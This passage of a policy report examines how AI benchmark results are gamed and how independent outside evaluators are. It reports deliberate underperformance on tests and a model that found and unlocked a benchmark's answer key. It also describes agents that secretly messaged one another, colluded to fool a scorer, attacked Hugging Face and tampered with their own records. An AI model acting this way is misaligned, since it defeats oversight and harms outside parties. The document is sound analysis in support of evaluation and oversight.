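LMArena (2025) revised its rules on 27 May, about a month after the paper appeared. It would mark a new model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once. A developer could therefore test up to 10 versions at once without getting the label.

The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, closed that gap. Any score based on votes from before a model's release is now "preliminary" until Arena has collected "enough fresh votes", though the rules no longer specify how many. The table compares these rules with the five changes Singh and colleagues had called for.

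| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Only the developer sees private results, and it can withdraw an unreleased model |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Remove open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose contests that reduce uncertainty about the ranking | Usually equal chances for each public model, with adjustments such as more contests for new and leading ones |
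| List every model removed from the leaderboard | A public list of models retired from contests |

Arena also now shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, which makes it harder to advertise a lead that is within the margin of error. But its promises about sharing data have become weaker. In May 2025 it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but in its 2026 rules it says only that it releases "a fraction of the data".

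Publishing the best of many attempts would do more harm in a legal test. A model one point short of China's pass mark has about a one-in-six chance of passing by luck. If its developer could draw ten separate samples of questions and report only the best score, the chance would rise to about 84 per cent.

Pre-registration would prevent this. The developer would name the version, the test and the number of runs before seeing any result, and then publish every run. This would cost little money, but competitors would learn how many versions a company had tried and how the rejected ones scored. An outsider also has to keep the record, because a developer that tests in private can leave out the runs it dislikes. Arena could easily keep this record, since it already sees every run. A regulator would find it much harder to confirm that a developer had reported every test it ran on its own computers.

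### Different models for different tests

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised a score of 1417 on the Arena leaderboard for Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place. It credited the score to an "experimental chat version". Developers who downloaded Maverick got the standard version, which was in 32nd place by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder also noted that models' scores often differed only marginally, so the drop in rank may exaggerate the drop in quality.

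The leaderboard's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, despite its title, reported that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Experimental". Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions.

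The question of intent came up again in January 2026, when Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, spoke to the *Financial Times*. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying the "results were fudged a little bit". He also said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

LeCun's remark is the closest thing to an admission of misconduct in any of these cases. It is not conclusive, because he was leaving to found a competing company and had not run the group that built Llama 4. But it fits what was already public. Meta advertised a score that did not come from the model it released, though a careful reader could have learned this from the announcement. The accusation of training on test questions remains unproven.

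Branford and Kraft call the Llama 4 results an "admitted manipulation" and a warning about the whole field, though they concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. Regulators can prevent a repeat without proving intent by requiring every reported score to come from one identified version of the model, the one the developer releases.

Such a rule matters even more for safety than for advertising, because without it a developer could report a high refusal rate from a cautious version of a model and a high helpfulness rate from a permissive one. Both figures would be accurate, but no customer could get a model that achieved both.

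Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the rules, requires a developer to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical if it wants a score listed at launch, before the model is generally available. If the models turn out to differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test it again.

This safeguard takes time because the developer must either stop changing the model before the tests begin or repeat the tests after each change. Outsiders can check an open model by downloading it, which is why Meta's substitution was discovered within days. Checking a closed model is harder because the developer can change it without changing its name.

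### Access to the questions

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of them, while most rivals scored around 2 per cent. A month later, many people learned that OpenAI owned the problems, which they had believed Epoch AI kept from every developer.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and has the questions and solutions for all but 50, for which it receives only the questions. Epoch AI can test any model on the benchmark and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to give the material to anyone else. As a result, no other developer had the same access.

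Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who was paying. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement. It then disclosed only that OpenAI had supported the work, and did not mention OpenAI's ownership or access to solutions until January 2025. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was involved, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that much.

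#### What OpenAI could have done with them

The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew wider attention to the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the post that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for openness. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

Several people in the discussion pointed out that a developer that promises not to train on a test can still run it on many experimental versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. The test then influences the model's design even though its questions never enter the training data. OpenAI has said that it did not use FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1.

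The 50 withheld solutions were supposed to let Epoch AI check OpenAI's results independently, but the set was not ready when OpenAI announced its score. In January 2025, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, also quoted in the discussion, said the institute was still developing the set and could not yet vouch for the 25 per cent score, though he personally believed it was legitimate. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post from early 2025, noted that results for the withheld set still did not seem to be public.

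The set is also small, at only 50 problems. Suppose a model scores 25 per cent on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Its score on the other 50 would have to be about 13 points lower before a tester could be 95 per cent confident that the difference wasn't luck. A tester could therefore detect wholesale memorisation but would probably miss a modest advantage.

Epoch AI published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, in which the model scored about 10 per cent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported that this was lower than the score OpenAI had originally stated. The gap could have innocent explanations. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power, and it tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. OpenAI also released a different version of o3 from the one it had tested in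 December.

Nothing public shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or invented its score. The secrecy is well established, because Epoch AI has described it in detail. A developer that pays for a test can still get an accurate result, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they say the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But readers in December 2024 couldn't judge how far to trust the score, because they didn't know that the company reporting it had the answers.

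#### What Epoch AI changed

After the criticism, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they start work, and to publish the same information without being asked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes the June 2026 version, discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and still has exclusive access to part of it.

Epoch AI had better terms with another developer, xAI, which paid for a test of its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish the results, good or bad. These terms protect against a developer suppressing a bad score, but an evaluator that wants more paid work may still be lenient.

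Disclosure costs a test maker almost nothing, though it could drive away a sponsor that insists on secrecy. Questions that no developer has seen are a stronger safeguard but far more expensive. A commenter on the FrontierMath post found payments of $300 to $1,000 per problem in Epoch AI's job advertisements and roughly estimated that the whole benchmark cost $400,000 to $2 million.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that such costs will rise faster and faster. A question is useful only if it is about as hard as the best models can manage, and fewer people can write one as models improve. A test maker also receives only part of a good test's benefit to the public, so it will tend to spend too little on new questions. This is a reason to fund tests with public money, provided the sponsor doesn't get access to the answers.

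### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can distort a result even if the developer does everything properly. If a model behaves better in situations that look like tests, its safety score will be too high. If it deliberately does worse in them, a test of dangerous abilities will make it look harmless. Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator, saw this deliberate underperformance in a 2024 experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill.

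In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 transcripts of both kinds, drawn from 61 datasets, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for human judges and 50 per cent for guessing.

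Other researchers count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reported such remarks in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated set of behaviour tests. This count is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary testing, but the model very often mentioned being in a test. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the same month, also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use.

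Opus 4.6 also used its recognition of a test to find the answers. In March 2026, Anthropic reported running the model on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. On two of them, the model concluded that it was probably in a test, identified the benchmark, and found and unlocked the answer key. Correcting for this and for more ordinary leaks changed the overall score by less than half a percentage point, but the case shows that a model can defeat a safeguard designed to keep answers from it.

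#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test and behave the same way regardless, so recognition alone doesn't make a clean result worthless. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour in a joint study in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covertly breaking rules, and the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned tests more often, and when the researchers edited its written reasoning to add or remove the idea that it was in a test, the rate of covert behaviour changed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

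Anthropic tried something similar with Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing the internal patterns associated with recognising a test. Misbehaviour became more common in some cases, although Anthropic still judged the model better behaved than its predecessors. These experiments suggest that recognising a test makes models look somewhat safer than they are, but don't show that models are generally hiding dangerous behaviour.

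The effect on a clean result can still be large. The model that refused all 1,000 harmful requests had an upper limit of about 0.3 per cent on its failure rate. If it recognised 800 of the requests as tests, and would refuse any request it recognised, only the other 200 would be evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the upper limit would rise to about 1.5 per cent. If it recognised all 1,000, the test would set no upper limit.

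A tester usually doesn't know how many requests the model recognised as tests. Discarding the transcripts that mention a test doesn't solve the problem, because the model may have recognised others without mentioning it. Even a harmful answer could be misleading if the model treated an obviously artificial scenario as fiction.

#### Why the usual safeguards fall short

The safeguards against selective reporting and leaked questions do little when a model can tell it is being tested. A model can recognise the style of a test question it has never seen, and publishing every run doesn't help if the model recognised all of them as tests. Using an outside tester, Apollo Research, didn't solve the problem either.

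More realistic tests make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. OpenAI reported this effect in its own models in December 2025, with tests built from real, anonymised conversations. Using real conversations puts users' privacy at some risk, and it works best for testing common requests. Few real conversations involve a serious attempt to build a biological weapon, so a test of that danger will usually have to be artificial.

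Researchers can also examine or alter the model's internal workings, as Anthropic did. This can reveal that a model recognises a test even when it never says so, but it requires scarce expertise and much deeper access than most outside testers get. Changes that suppress this recognition may also affect other behaviour.

Developers could easily lower the reported rate of evaluation awareness by training models not to mention tests. The transcripts would look more natural, but the model might recognise tests as often as before. A regulator that set a maximum rate would give developers a reason to do this.

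## Are outside evaluators independent of the companies they test?

Private evaluators can record every test run, keep questions secret and, with enough access, look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. None of this helps if they won't publish results the developer dislikes. How much of the missing oversight they can supply therefore depends on who pays them, who picks them and who can shut them out. These became practical questions in September 2026, when leading developers promised to let evaluators work inside their offices.

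### Evaluators move in

In an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as the finished models. In the passage, which Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

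Anthropic announced a deal with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that it said pooled or government funding would be better.

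On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon test, had started work with access close to that of the company's own risk-assessment staff. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio, which helped write the virology test, as an evaluator, and said it was in early talks with several other organisations.

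Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can remove non-public information before METR publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted from it most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, so readers know that the conclusions rest on evidence they can't see or check.

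No law obliges Anthropic to host METR, so Anthropic can end the arrangement. The comparison with banks fails here, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Removing an evaluator after such a public promise would be embarrassing, but a company could instead reduce the evaluator's access gradually.

OpenAI's version is more limited, although Sam Altman had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two are research organisations that study how models behave and work internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment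 tests.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he also praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might not be able to tell whether the models would act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo could complain in public because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits on its work. Granting that right places little burden on a developer, and without it outsiders might have mistaken an inconclusive result for a reassuring one.

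### The open letter and AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of twelve organisations that test AI systems or work on how to test them. On the day of the Accenture announcement it published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They called on every frontier developer to embed evaluators on at least these terms:

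- Developers do not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- Each developer takes in several evaluators with different expertise, who can say where they disagree with one another and with the company.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the board. Redactions follow a time-limited process and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
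- Developers do not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering findings, and the evaluator's funding is secure enough to survive them.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

Some of the signatories work for evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, so they had a commercial or professional interest in more embedding. The conditions would also exclude some of their possible competitors, and Accenture is the obvious candidate. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 of its staff would learn to use Claude and help clients adopt it. A damaging evaluation of Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

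Accenture's size does little to protect its evaluators' independence. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, also well under 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue, and still approved accounts that Enron had to restate the next year. The partners who dealt with Enron depended on that client far more than the firm did. Faculty had only a few hundred employees when Accenture announced in January 2026 that it was buying the company, so its evaluators may depend on Anthropic in the same way.

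A developer can meet the condition on redactions and still withhold most of the evidence from the public, because the signatories accept intellectual property as a reason to redact. Anthropic could probably defend nearly everything it removed from METR's assessment on that ground.

The letter cites AEF-1, a standard the Forum published in December 2025, as an example of how to write such terms down. Its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for the evaluator to fill in. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters.

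*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several of AEF-1's clauses on independence. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it. Under the same section, evaluators are also asked whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. AEF-1 thus rules out control by the developer but handles most other ties through disclosure.

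### The case against the evaluators

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has written two critiques of the Forum, objects to the word "simultaneously". An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and METR still answered "No" on the checklist. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

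Another gap concerns evaluators with ties to competitors of the companies they test. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but points out that section 2.2 wouldn't forbid such control. The American bodies that write heart-disease guidelines are stricter. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can join the debate but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

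A few extra lines in the checklist would easily close both gaps, but the broader complaint is harder to address. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces links between wealthy investors in AI companies, the charities they fund, and the evaluators those charities support. Staff move between all three. The chief executive of one Forum member, Guidelight, had previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked for a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were Shell and BP, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors.

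SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, applies the same reasoning to METR. METR shares a building with some employees of AI companies, and it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to them. It split off from an organisation partly funded by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

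Gyges also suspects that Coefficient money reached METR by tacit agreement, through a $10 million grant from the research organisation RAND, but admits having no proof of such an agreement. There is firmer evidence for the objection about staff numbers. METR has told journalists that it employs about 35 people, while Anthropic employs thousands. Six evaluators can examine a few important questions, but they can't monitor the company.

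The chain of donors is weaker evidence of leniency than it appears. An investor in Anthropic who also pays for evaluations might want Anthropic to do well, or might be paying because they fear the technology. An evaluator that depends on fearful donors has a reason to find danger, since alarming results make its work look more important. The oil comparison doesn't account for this incentive, because nobody funds an inspector of oil companies out of fear that the inspector will find too little.

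The network probably has more influence on which dangers evaluators look for. People who share funders, offices and former employers tend to agree on what matters. METR mostly studies whether AI systems could act against human control, and Apollo's work at OpenAI is closely related. Someone more worried about discrimination or lost jobs might reasonably feel that this group doesn't represent them, even if every measurement it publishes is correct.

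### What METR's record shows

METR defends its independence mainly by saying that it takes no payment from the developers it assesses. It has other funding, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it does accept free use of the developers' models. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell model use. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they save it money.

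METR's other defence is disclosure. METR itself reported the job talks with Anthropic, on the same page as the assessment, although AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment didn't require it to. But according to Bak-Coleman, a May 2026 METR report that covered OpenAI credited someone who had recently worked at OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention this. Disclosure also doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The standard in METR's internal policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Many outsiders would trust it materially less if they learned that one of the assessors hoped to join the company.

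Defenders of the current evaluators can also argue that few people know how to get the best performance out of a frontier model or how to read its training records. Many of them learned at a developer, so a ban on former employees might leave nobody to do the work. That is a fair argument against a ban, but not against a rule like the one at *PNAS*, which excludes nobody and requires disclosure only for the last four years. It also doesn't justify letting someone negotiate for a job with the company they are assessing. METR could have moved that person to another project for a few weeks.

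The best evidence of METR's independence is that it has contradicted Anthropic in public. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, said that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that judgement shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when an evaluator under the company's influence would have had a strong reason to keep quiet.

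These reviews make it hard to believe that METR simply tells Anthropic what it wants to hear. But METR didn't call for Anthropic to withdraw a model in either review, so they don't show what would happen if more were at stake, for example if a finding would delay a profitable launch.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, warned in a personal essay that the science did not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies rarely make standardised claims that someone could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. An AI evaluator who disagrees with a company therefore often has only a different opinion to offer, where an accountant could cite a rule. This makes it easier for the company to dismiss the evaluator and harder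 for the public to notice if the evaluator has become too lenient.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a known software flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many worked together on ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 went on to attack the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known the attack was under way.

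OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, to investigate. Three people spent six days in OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The figures above come from their report, which is unflattering to OpenAI. They also found that about 7 per cent of the agents whose records they read had tampered with those records, usually as a small experiment.

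But OpenAI had a good deal of control over the terms. It chose which dates the investigators could examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. These questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate, which are among the things a regulator would most want to know. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the investigators to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning.

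METR had earlier said that a thorough inquiry would need the ability to run every model involved, complete records, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data, according to The Decoder. The investigators read a large set of records and spoke to nine researchers, but they couldn't run the main model behind the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had locked the model away after the incident. The investigators also had to ask for data instead of retrieving it themselves.

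Asking for more access worked fairly well. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected. After the investigators explained what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they ended up with about 1,300. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra access, but the quality of the inquiry depended on the company's goodwill. US air accident investigators, by contrast, decide for themselves what to examine and can subpoena records if an airline refuses to provide them.

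#### Free credits and future invitations

METR took no fee for the inquiry but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so AI agents did much of the reading. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a California State Senate news item on a state senator's website, points out that the model doing this work came from the same family as models in the attack. Some of the agents under investigation in fact ran on the same model the investigators used, GPT-5.6 Sol.

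There is no sign that the model protected other agents. The investigators did find that it missed some of the tampering, which they attributed mostly to the complexity of the records. Running a sample of the records through another developer's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send them to a competitor.

The credits look less important as a source of financial pressure. They were worth just over 0.5 per cent of the $71 million METR had recently raised. METR could probably have paid for them itself, but a smaller evaluator could not have spent $67,000 a day.

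METR's need for future invitations is a bigger problem. The investigators wrote in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next incident, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redacting. OpenAI's comments also led them to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

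METR's disclosure is the strongest evidence on either side of the dispute. It supports the critics, because an evaluator with no fee to lose still softened its presentation to some extent to keep its access. It also supports METR, because a captured evaluator would have been very unlikely to volunteer the information. The pressure affected tone and emphasis, which few readers can check. Because it came from the company's control of access, a rule that only forbids payment would not have removed it.

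An evaluator with no access would be free of this pressure but would have much less to report. METR says its October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring uncovered several new weaknesses, which is evidence that deep access can reveal gaps.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Nobody has run an experiment on how the way AI evaluators are chosen and paid affects their work. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

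Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years. They described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee. Other technicians returned to the plants to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. The remaining plants carried on as before.

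Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of the plants were over the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant.

Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by a modest amount, about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they were more honest under the new rules than under the old ones. The difference therefore can't be explained by one group having better auditors.

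That last finding is directly relevant to the argument about METR, much of which is about the character and friendships of its staff. In Gujarat, whether the same professionals told the truth depended on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone would check.

The comparison has limits, some of which the table shows.

| | Gujarat's new rules | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
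| Who chooses the evaluator? | Random assignment | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | A central fund | METR's donors, with free tokens from developers | Anthropic |
| Can the company refuse? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What is the result compared with? | A legal limit | Mainly the company's own thresholds and claims | No agreed standard yet |

Two competent technicians should get similar particulate readings from the same chimney because they are measuring a physical quantity. An AI evaluator who concludes that a model is unlikely to deceive its overseers has no comparable quantity to measure, so a second team might disagree even if both were honest. Repeat checks would work well for benchmark scores and much less well for overall judgements of risk.

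Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, many auditors and a regulator that could shut a plant down. There are few frontier developers and few evaluators able to assess them, so random assignment would often pick an evaluator with a conflict of interest or the wrong expertise. The plants may have cut their pollution because they feared the regulator, not the auditor. American developers have less to fear, since no US agency has a general power to act on an evaluator's report.

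The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. METR already takes no fee, so it has much of the benefit if most of that came from changing who paid, but almost none if it came from random assignment and repeat checks.

### Terms that would settle the dispute

A fund that developers pay into but don't control would pay evaluators without making them depend on the companies they test. Each developer's contribution would be fixed in advance, and the fund would cover computing costs as well as salaries, so that no evaluator had to accept free credits from a company it was investigating. Pooled inspection has worked before in Germany, where owners of steam boilers set up joint societies in the 1860s to inspect them. These societies became the TÜV inspection bodies, and Tech Policy Press carried a proposal to model AI assessors on them. The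 boiler owners ran the societies themselves, but they were also at risk from explosions. A dangerous AI model could mostly harm people outside the company that built it, so developers shouldn't run the fund.

The fund should also choose the evaluator. It would keep a list of qualified evaluators, exclude anyone with a recent tie to the developer or a competitor, and choose at random from the rest. The developer could object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a security risk, but could not propose a replacement. Evaluators would agree not to discuss jobs with the company during the work or for a year afterwards. California's SB 813 and the White House accord both let the developer choose the evaluator.

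The Forum's standard of giving outside evaluators the same access as the company's own senior risk staff is about right, but that access needs a fixed term that the developer can't cut short. Someone other than the developer should rule on disputed redactions. A regulator with suitable security clearance could receive the full report, so that evidence too sensitive to publish would still reach somebody who could act on it. Only a law could guarantee all this, because a company can withdraw from any voluntary arrangement.

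Because Accenture's main problem is pay and METR's is access, a fund alone would help Accenture a great deal but would hardly change METR's position. The developer would still decide whether to invite METR back. If a legislature could fix only one thing for METR, it should take that decision away from the developer.

Developers and evaluators could test how much it matters who chooses the evaluator. For each assessment, a coin toss could decide whether the developer or the fund makes the choice. If five developers each released four models a year, and each release needed an assessment in five areas of risk, there would be 100 assessments a year. Suppose evaluators chosen by developers rejected the company's safety case 20 per cent of the time, and those chosen by the fund did so 40 per cent of the time. It would take about 160 assessments, or less than two years' work, to have an 80 per cent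 chance of detecting that difference. In practice it would take longer, because assessments of the same company are not independent of one another. A quicker method would be to have both kinds of evaluator assess the same model without seeing each other's work, and to publish the two reports together.

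## Who corrects, replaces and discloses the tests?

An honest evaluator with full access will still report the wrong score if the test's answers are wrong. Tests also become less useful as models improve and questions leak into training data. When a rule relies on a test, somebody has to notice such problems and have the power to fix them. Nobody had a duty to find and fix problems in any of the three widely used tests below.

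### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair an earlier test, SWE-bench. The company had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original and kept 500. Scores on the test mattered for safety as well as publicity. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the ability to complete software tasks alone as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's safety policy at the time.

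By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the test was at fault, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 23 February 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

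They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent). The most common fault was a test that rejected correct work because it required details the instructions left out. One task, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description. Faults like this make a model look less capable, and therefore less risky, than it is.

The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model had trouble with them. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the full 500, and there may be more among the 362 that the audit did not cover. If models could solve those 82 only through luck or prior knowledge, the highest score possible without either would be 83.6 per cent. The best model was only about 13 tasks short of that.

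OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three reproduced details of some problems or their official solutions. Contamination raised scores while the faulty tests lowered them, and nobody could say how much either had changed a particular score.

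OpenAI stopped reporting the score 18 months after releasing the test and urged other developers to do the same, though none of them had to. OpenAI was not a neutral judge, since a model from its rival Anthropic had the best score. But it published examples that any programmer can check, so the case against the test doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI.

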